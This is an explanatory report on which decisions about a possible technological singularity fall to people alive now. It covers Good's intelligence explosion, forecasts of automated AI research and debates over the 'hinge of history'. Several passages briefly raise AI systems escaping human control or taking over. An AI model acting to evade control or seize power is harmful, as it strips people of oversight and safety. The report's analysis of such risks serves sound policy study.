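# Policy before the technological singularity: which decisions fall to people alive now

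## The question and the argument behind it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more capable than people drive technological change too fast for humans to foresee or to steer by ordinary means. Mathematicians raised the possibility in the early years of electronic computing, and science-fiction writers made it familiar. In the 2020s, company heads and legislators began to argue about it as a policy issue, and much of that argument is about timing. If human institutions cannot keep up once machines do most of the research, people have to make some choices before that point or lose the chance, and those people may well be alive today.

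On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a post that "how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence" for the future (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had just claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI system Claude. Nobody had yet checked the proof, as Giella noted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). Most of the reasoning behind Wang's warning is much older than the AI systems that prompted it.

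### From Good to Vinge

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. They educate the second machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever from that point, and he guessed the date would be 1978.

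Three years later, Good tightened this into a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

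The explosion does not follow from the definition alone, since each new machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, wrote that a runaway requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each sets off only half an improvement, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and progress stalls at 2. At an average of 0.9, it stalls at 10. Above 1, the total grows until physical limits stop it. Good gave no reason to expect an average above 1, and people still dispute whether it would be.

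The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the technological singularity its name. According to a colleague, John von Neumann had already spoken of technology approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, but Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. It lists several routes to it, including AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, and improvements to the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

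Vinge based his case for unpredictability on a comparison between humans and other animals. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run through alternatives in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and humans, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they tried to extrapolate in concrete detail and kept reaching a point beyond which they could not.

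### Three uses of one word

People use "singularity" to mean at least three different things, and Yudkowsky complained that they lump them together. Some mean accelerating growth, in which advances in technology speed up further advances. The bold version of this view, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that this growth follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Vinge's followers mean unpredictability, since you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do. In Good's tradition, the word means that machines surpass people and then improve themselves.

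Mild versions of these claims support one another, but strong ones contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that humans can predict what that AI will do and that progress will continue at the pace humans set.

Governments could schedule their decisions if growth were smooth and datable. If the future were completely unpredictable, preparation would be pointless, because nobody could tell a helpful measure from a harmful one. The argument about early choices therefore needs a weaker idea than Vinge's boldest version, one in which machines surpass people at research and events move too fast for ordinary decision-making, but people can still foresee some of the consequences in outline.

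*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates what "outrun" might mean by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for such a change. In their compressed century, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. If human thought sped up by the same factor, the same history would happen sooner. But human thought would not speed up, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. They therefore suggest that a fairer picture is a century of normal technical change in which everybody is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

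In this report, *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. President Trump uses the word to mean AI in general, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* points out. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI building its own successors, and it is "full" when no human takes part. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid rise in capability that could result. Wang expects AI to do AI research on its own soon and to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

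*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is broader than Good's docility, but it does not rule out harmful aims. A perfectly aligned system could help its owner seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI.

### The argument in five premises

The case for deciding early comes in many versions, most of them loose. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

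1. A singularity may come while today's decision-makers are still in office, or at least still alive.
2. These people can affect how it goes more than people at most other times could.
3. What they settle may last. In the extreme case it produces *lock-in*, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to be reversed for a very long time.
4. Some of the choices do not allow *deferral*: nobody can leave them to later people, or to people advised by aligned superintelligence.
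5. On those choices, acting early does more good than harm.

The conclusion is that these choices fall to people alive now, meaning only that nobody else will be in a position to make them. Whether people alive now have any right to make them is a separate question.

Vinge made part of this argument in 1993. He believed that human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, but he also wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, and compared this to starting an avalanche. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then quite likely follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value if uncontrolled, or benefit them enormously if controlled. These three claims support premise 1 and indicate how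 much is at stake. They don't establish what has to be decided this decade, so the argument also needs premises 4 and 5. Premise 2 resembles the philosopher Derek Parfit's broader claim about the importance of the next few centuries.

The word "may" in premise 1 is important. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what good policy would look like if superintelligence were on the way. They don't argue that it is likely, and they leave readers to judge the odds. A reader can therefore take the argument seriously without sharing the view in *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that nobody should rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

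Still, if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

### How each premise can fail alone

The premises are also logically separate: for each of them there is a position that denies it and leaves the other four standing.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies the first premise. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote in reply to the alarm over Wang's post, as Common Dreams reports. The danger she sees is authoritarian people with powerful tools. She could still think present choices momentous and lasting, for reasons unrelated to a singularity. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacks a related claim, that superintelligence is inevitable, made by technologists who present themselves as the only people able to keep everyone else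 safe. This is a fair reason to distrust those technologists, but a weaker objection to the premise, which is only about what may happen.

The economist Noah Smith accepts that AI will look godlike within our lifetimes but rejects premise 2. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on his blog Noahpinion, he argues that an explosion will happen if it is possible, and that people can do very little about how it turns out. He estimates that halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. A complete halt would prevent it, but he does not believe anyone could bring one about. His estimates cover only delay, but who controls the first superintelligent systems, and under what agreements, could matter a great deal even if the date stayed the same.

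Smith also argues that even if alignment research sped up along with everything else, the superintelligent AI would be doing that research and would decide its own alignment. Someone who accepted this argument but not his pessimism about delay would reject only premise 3. On this view, today's developers might have enormous power over which systems come first and how those systems behave in their first year, but that influence would not last, because the systems would later rewrite whatever people had put into them.

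Some of the people who expect superintelligence and care most about it reject premise 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and reject, a common "all or nothing" view that either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds and aligned AI solves every other problem. On that view, people should work on alignment and defer the rest. Good held an early form of it in 1962. His machines, if "properly motivated", would give political and economic advice, which would be needed to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation the machines themselves had caused. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations. But people would first have to motivate the machines properly and put the United Nations in control. Even the most thorough deferral leaves a few things to do in advance, so the disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is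 over how many.

Premise 5 can fail even if all the earlier premises hold. A choice may be important, lasting and impossible to postpone, yet people may know so little that whatever they do makes matters worse. Vinge acknowledged this difficulty when he used the comparison of an avalanche, where nobody can be sure which nudge is the right one. He was more direct about prohibition, arguing that automation brings such advantages in trade, war and even art that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good went further. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, the opposite of what today's campaigners urge. If he was right, early restraint is the dangerous choice. Neither man's argument rules out other kinds of early action, such as safety research or agreements between rivals.

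### High stakes and urgency

Public debate tends to conflate the claim that a choice matters enormously with the claim that someone has to make it now. Wang, for example, wrote in his post that the coming year would have great consequence and that the industry should leave its "default path". According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang gave no hint of what to do instead. Fithian himself proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international deal with China, which may be right but does not follow from the size of the stakes.

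A small calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance of choosing well now and *r* the chance of choosing well later, when people know more. Let *p* be the chance that the choice is still open by then, and *d* the chance that things turn out well anyway if it has closed. Waiting is the better course when

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *d* > *q*.

With *q* at 0.6, *r* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.3, waiting is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. The value of a good outcome multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels, so the threshold would stay at one half even if the stakes were ten times as large. The stakes do affect how much effort a choice deserves, including effort to learn more before making it.

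Urgency has to come from another source, such as a closing window (a low *p*). MacAskill and Moorhouse think, for example, that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. Another source is that we may learn nothing useful in time, so that *r* is no better than *q*. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving holds something like this view. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to arrive too late.

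A single subject can involve both decisions that can wait and decisions that can't. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to open up the resources of space to self-replicating spacecraft. People can wait a very long time to decide what to do with distant galaxies, provided nobody has taken them in the meantime, but they might have to settle who may claim them, and under what rules, before the first spacecraft leave.

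## Whether people alive now are likely to face a singularity

The first premise has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that a singularity may come while today's decision-makers are still in office, so within perhaps fifteen years. The weak version is only that some people now living will see one, and someone who is 20 today can expect to live into the 2080s.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for something close to the strong version. They use the compressed century described earlier as a thought experiment, but they also conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will more likely than not produce a real one unless the world agrees to slow down.

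### A century of progress in a decade

Their calculation compares the growth of human and AI research effort, meaning the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends. The price of running a model at a given level of ability falls roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The hardware available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Each year, then, the same hardware can run ten times as many copies of a model, and there is 2.5 times as much hardware, so the number of copies grows 25-fold. This is an increase of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate.

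MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is a low estimate. Developers could use the same gains to run smarter models instead of more of them, and refinements after the main training run may add another factor of three.

Growth this fast would give very little warning to anyone who watched only total research effort. Suppose AI systems contribute a thousandth as much research as people do. Total effort rises by about 6% over the next year, with most of the increase coming from people. It then rises by 60% in the second year and almost tenfold in the third.

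But a copy counts as a researcher only if it can do a researcher's job. If a system cannot design a useful experiment, running a million copies of it will not change that. The calculation therefore depends on the separate claim that AI will come to do almost all the thinking involved in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

Progress speeds up by less than the increase in research effort. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work (the "fishing out" effect). People working at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts (the "stepping on toes" effect). Without these effects, ten times the effort would be enough for ten times the pace. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow 600-fold over that decade, or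 slightly less than double every year.

They then check this against a deliberately cautious scenario. AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. From then on, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the hardware for running models doubles. Effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which in their model is enough for more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, and the scenario still supplies a thousand times that. (Later in the essay they put the cautious increase at ten billion-fold. The argument works with either number.)

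The margin is too large for any plausible error in the growth rates to eliminate it. The argument's weakest assumption is that thinking can replace the other inputs research needs. If progress in some field depends on an input that stays fixed, such as the number of patients in drug trials, ten million times as much thinking may achieve very little there.

The cautious scenario also includes no intelligence explosion. AI systems become cheaper and more numerous at a slower rate than today, and the calculation does not require them to speed up their own development. Doubting that recursive self-improvement will continue is therefore not enough to refute the scenario. Self-improvement mainly affects how soon AI matches human researchers and how abruptly it surpasses them.

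### How much AI research AI already does

MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in March 2025, had to rely mostly on benchmarks. AI companies have since published figures about their own work, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. GovAI (2026), a research institute that published a summary of the paper, adds that OpenAI now reports that AI systems routinely complete tasks that would take its staff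 days.

These are the companies' own numbers, and they measure activity rather than progress. If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI does that part instantly while everything else stays the same, the work as a whole goes only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the remaining 74%, so the true gain could be larger, but we can't calculate how much larger from the 26% alone. Chan and colleagues themselves point out that success on benchmarks may not raise productivity in practice, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

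CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of this trend in its report on a workshop it held in July 2025. Some observers see a step towards fully automated AI research, and others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The figures fit both readings so far. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

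### Whether the process feeds itself

If AI systems did all AI research, two quantities, which economists call λ and β, would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. The first, λ, measures how much progress responds to a larger workforce. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers makes improvements arrive twice as fast. The second, β, measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

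Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three branches of AI research and found central values of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

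The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that believers in a singularity assume rapid growth in machine intelligence without good enough evidence. The uncertainty in these estimates gives his argument some support. In two of the three branches, the 90% interval extends below 1, and in one of them it runs from 0.73 to 2.09. At 0.73, with β set to 1, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take roughly eight years instead of 17 months. Past data may also overstate the returns to software research, because computing power was growing quickly in the same period and may have caused some of the progress. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise the ratio.

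Even in the slow case, software would become 500 times as efficient in eight years. Few institutions could treat that as normal, though it would not amount to an explosion.

People still do much of the work today, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the existing feedback is already strong enough. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He and his co-authors look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three responses:

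(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If their product is above 1, a gain in algorithms leads to a further, larger gain.

One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing AI models. For Yudkowsky's chain reaction to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each improvement sets off about 0.6 of another (9/15), so the reaction dies down unless companies keep adding people and chips, as they are doing now.

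The 9% may not hold for long, because Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it has been rising. It is also imprecise. In a research note (METR, 2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The model may not account for research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, considers a model with a threshold of 0.154 per index point, which matches Cunningham and colleagues' 15%. In that model, better AI helps only by getting more research out of the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If better taste also gets more out of the computing power spent on experiments, the feedback is stronger than the model implies. But each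 *TasteVal* task runs on a single chip and returns fast, clean scores, while frontier research runs at a far larger scale.

Other work points towards bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper from making it more capable, two improvements that usually go under one name. Cheaper AI means more automated researchers. More capable AI raises the limit on what they could achieve together but adds no researchers, and exponential progress cannot continue unless their number grows. Some tasks may also still require people, and if the share of such tasks shrinks too slowly, they will hold back research. For example, if people had to do 5% of the work at their present speed and machines did the rest instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast.

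Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other paid work. Research at AI companies would then speed up sharply, while hospitals and building firms would be affected much less. This would hardly count as a singularity by the definition used here, although it could look like one to people working in an AI laboratory.

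Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more broadly that friction will keep the trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential, because more agents and more computing power bring more waste and repetition. It also predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. So a person can reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still think governments have little time.

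### Experiments that thinking cannot hurry

Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, emphasizes the point about fixed inputs in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He treats intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. A more intelligent researcher may choose better tests, but each test still takes the same amount of time.

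In his model, an agent of intelligence *s* picks the best available hypothesis with probability *s* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *f* of the candidates are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

If a tenth of the candidates are productive, an agent at 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.91 and an agent at 0.1 with probability 0.19, so the cleverer agent makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive candidates become rarer, but it never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. In Luuk's simulations, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical science, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software.

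The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agent runs one test at a time and cannot design faster tests or replace them with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, expect AI researchers to run experiments in parallel, reuse old data, and plan each experiment with a level of care that would be far too expensive today. They also note that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even while clinical trials slowed progress in medicine.

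Luuk is also arguing against a fast takeoff, which he defines as one that takes between minutes and a couple of weeks, far faster than a century of progress in a decade. Slow experiments are a strong reason to doubt that anything so abrupt could happen in the physical world, but a much weaker reason to doubt a change that takes ten years. Luuk also accepts that slow experiments are largely not a problem in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. It does have one slow experiment, since a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far that will go.

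### What the forecasts date

Forecasts of "when AI arrives" often refer to different events, so comparing only their dates is misleading. Some of the best-known predictions, including Good's, have also been wrong.

The earliest dates come from extending a trend that METR tracks in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Moving from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires between four and five doublings, or about two and a half years at the older rate and a little over one year at the newer rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse used the older rate, while Chan and colleagues used the newer one.

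The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how fast AI would improve after it had taken over all the coding in AI research. The model can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes progress go faster and faster. This happens in 51% of simulations under one set of assumptions and in 88% with *TasteVal*'s estimate of how quickly taste improves, so the result depends heavily on a single uncertain number.

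| Event | Date or chance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do many tasks that take an expert up to a month | 2028 to 2031, if the older trend holds | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| AI can do AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if the newer trend holds | Chan and colleagues |
| AI can do almost all the thinking in research | Likely by 2045, possible by 2035 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
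| Better taste alone makes AI progress accelerate, once AI does all the coding | 51% or 88%, with no date | *TasteVal* |

None of these events is a singularity. Even if the 2028 date is right, decades could pass before machines outpace human institutions, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research and the bottlenecks may continue to slow progress. The strong version of the premise is therefore only a serious possibility. The weak version is much safer to accept, because rejecting it requires confidence that AI will take more than half a century to overtake human researchers, and the evidence from 2026 gives little basis for that confidence.

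### Starting before anyone is sure

Chan and colleagues observe that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish and would come too late if work on them began only once dangerous capabilities existed. To have a treaty or an agency ready in time, governments have to start years earlier, when the evidence will probably still be disputed.

A chance of early arrival is not enough on its own to justify starting now. Suppose governments can begin an inspection agency at the start of 2027 and have it ready in 2032, or wait three years for better evidence and have it ready in 2035. Both plans fail if the need arises before 2032, and both succeed if it arises in 2035 or later. Starting in 2027 helps only if the need first arises between 2032 and 2034, so that is the probability to estimate.

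Suppose the agency costs $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if it were ready in time, and there is an even chance that three more years of evidence would show it to be unnecessary. Waiting then saves $1 billion on average. Starting now gains $100 billion multiplied by the chance that the agency will be needed within those three years. If that chance is 10%, the gain is $10 billion, and starting is clearly right, even for someone who thinks a singularity will most likely come after 2034 or never. The break-even point is 1%, and below that governments should wait.

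The threshold rises quickly if starting early does harm. A hastily designed agency might obstruct useful research or protect a favoured company. The sociologist Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that merely expecting a singularity could set off serious social conflict, whether or not one arrives, and a government that visibly prepares for one may strengthen that expectation. If starting three years early did $10 billion of harm, the threshold would be 11%, and a 10% chance would no longer be enough.

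People who take the mid-2028 date seriously have less use for projects that take five years to build. They need measures that work within months, such as reporting rules for companies, or some way of slowing AI development until the longer projects are ready.

Governments can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by preparing measures before deciding whether to use them. Chan and colleagues recommend making plans in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. For instance, officials could develop methods for verifying what happens in data centres and negotiate a draft agreement without yet restricting anybody. They could then wait much of the five years before having to decide whether to bring the agreement into force.

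## Whether people alive now are unusually influential

The second premise is that people alive now can do an unusual amount to influence a singularity. Even if one comes within their lifetimes, they may be unable to do much about it, or no more than people born later could. The best-known statement of the premise comes from Parfit, who wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

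MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit asserted in his books that people alive now are unusually influential, but didn't argue for it. MacAskill knows of two scenarios in which this would be true. In the first, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", people have the technology to destroy themselves but lack the wisdom to handle it, and the danger falls sharply if they survive this period. In the second, somebody soon invents a technology, most likely superintelligence, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values permanently.

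To make the claim testable, MacAskill replaces "important" with *influentialness*, which is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. Direct spending excludes investment, which for MacAskill includes recruiting more altruists as well as saving money. The definition covers what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have kept him out of politics, was highly influential even if he did nothing. People must also be able to know that they have the opportunity. A hunter-gatherer may have had a chance to shape the whole human future, but he was not influential in this sense if he had no means of knowing it.

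MacAskill then tests the very strong claim that people alive now are among, say, the million most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to have an astronomical number of members. He thinks this is quite unlikely. Premise 2 is much weaker, since it says only that people now can do more than people at most other times could. MacAskill's reply to weaker claims is that if some later time is more influential still, altruists should save their resources for it. That reply works for money but not for a seat at the negotiations over the first superintelligence, which can't be saved for later.

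### The base-rate argument

Suppose civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries, one of which is the most influential. Before looking at any evidence, there is no reason to favour this century, so the chance that it is the most influential is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. To reach a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a person needs evidence that is about 1,100 (9,999 ÷ 9) times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it is not. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor.

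For comparison, MacAskill notes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as "decisive". A factor of 100 would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 100. MacAskill's own prior probabilities are lower than 1 in 10,000. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, and the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior chance is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 10% takes a Bayes factor of more than 10 million.

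A claim with a tiny prior probability can still be believable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people who see the cards dealt are right to believe what they see. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is more like seeing the pack dealt in perfect order, which probably means that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if you seem to be living at the hinge of history, he thinks a mistake in your reasoning is the likelier explanation. Two biases could cause that mistake. Present events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. MacAskill's example of the first bias is Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher who urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

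*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), an earlier version of the argument, quantified this suspicion. Early Christians, the leaders of the Reformation and people who lived through the world wars might all have had seemingly good evidence that they lived at the most influential time. If such evidence appeared in only one of the last hundred centuries, it appears 1% of the time even when the claim is false, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 100. MacAskill put his own credence between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". He had the impression that many people who shared his concern for the distant future would say more than 30%.

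The prospect of a singularity within decades changes the kind of evidence available. In 2020 MacAskill could describe the case for the hinge as a set of informal arguments, generally without data or extrapolated trends. METR's record of task lengths and the companies' figures on automated research are data, however imperfect, of a kind Li Si didn't have. But they only show how fast AI is improving, and a singularity could happen this century without anyone being able to steer it, as Noah Smith expects. The claim can be split into two probabilities. If the chance of a singularity this century is 40%, and the chance that the century of the singularity is the most influential one is 25%, the product is 10%. Someone who finds 10% absurd has to say which of the two numbers is too high. The base rate is weak evidence about the first, which depends on how AI research goes, but a better reason for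 modesty about the second.

Critics have also questioned whether every century should be given an equal chance of being the most influential. One commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post observed that the same principle would have made people reaching the Moon in humanity's first million years seem far too unlikely. Another partly supported MacAskill by noting that the greatest event of a kind need not come early, even though the first tends to.

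### Two objections to the prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, replied under the same post that the argument's conclusion depends mostly on the choice of prior. Extinction can happen only once, and an early lock-in rules out a later one, so he thinks earlier centuries should get a higher prior chance than later ones. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule that an event that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives 1 in 2,002. Ord would rather count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to roughly 5%, or 2.5% on the variant he prefers. Fairly ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10%.

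MacAskill answered that by this rule the first human being should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The rule's chances also don't add up to 100%, even though someone has to be the most influential. If there are only three people, the chances total 75%. Ord said he would not apply the rule to strength, because a strong person today does not prevent a stronger one later. He also admitted that under the simple version of his rule, the decisive event would almost certainly have happened already. Both priors therefore have awkward consequences. These objections don't refute Ord's more modest claim that the chance should fall over time. MacAskill has some sympathy with that claim, but they disagree about how fast the chance falls.

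Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, makes a different objection in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill's prior comes from the *self-sampling assumption*, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the relevant group of people. Mogensen works within this principle but argues that MacAskill applies it to the wrong claim. MacAskill's definition of the hinge of history includes a vast future, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity may have no future. If people knew that MacAskill's version was true, they would know humanity was going to survive, so nobody would need to hurry to prevent extinction.

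Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is vast. The prior then changes a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, and a 90% chance that there are 10,000 centuries, counting this one. The average number is about 9,000, and it is tempting to conclude that the prior is 1 in 9,000. But self-sampling requires the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries, and not 1 divided by the average *N*:

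0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%.

Almost all of this comes from the case in which the present century has no later rivals.

If this century is the last, it seems to be the most influential only because no others follow it, and if humanity does have a long future, the chance that this century is the most influential is still 1 in 10,000. In a note he added to his post in 2020, MacAskill said that the claim to assess is that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. But the chance that this century is the last matters if people could prevent that, because their choices would then decide whether the other 9,999 centuries happen, which is close to what Parfit meant. If nobody could prevent it, the 10% figure doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Mogensen's correction therefore removes the astronomically small prior but doesn't show that anyone can reduce the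 danger. A coming singularity raises the chance that this century is the last, and someone as worried as Geoffrey Irving would consider 10% far too low.

### Which later people are the rivals

MacAskill compares people alive now with everyone who will ever live. But when deciding how to use money or effort, the right comparison is with future people who could actually receive those resources. Nobody can send resources into the past, and probably nobody can send them a million years ahead. MacAskill accepts this point, which he credits to Greg Lewis, and considers a claim restricted to the next thousand years. He finds it more plausible but still unlikely, because the next few centuries may well share the features that make the present look special, such as rapid growth.

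The restriction changes the probabilities greatly. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* supposes that altruists should spend what they have during one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years. The prior chance that we are in that period now is 1 in 50. Evidence with a Bayes factor between 5 and 6 would raise the probability to 10%.

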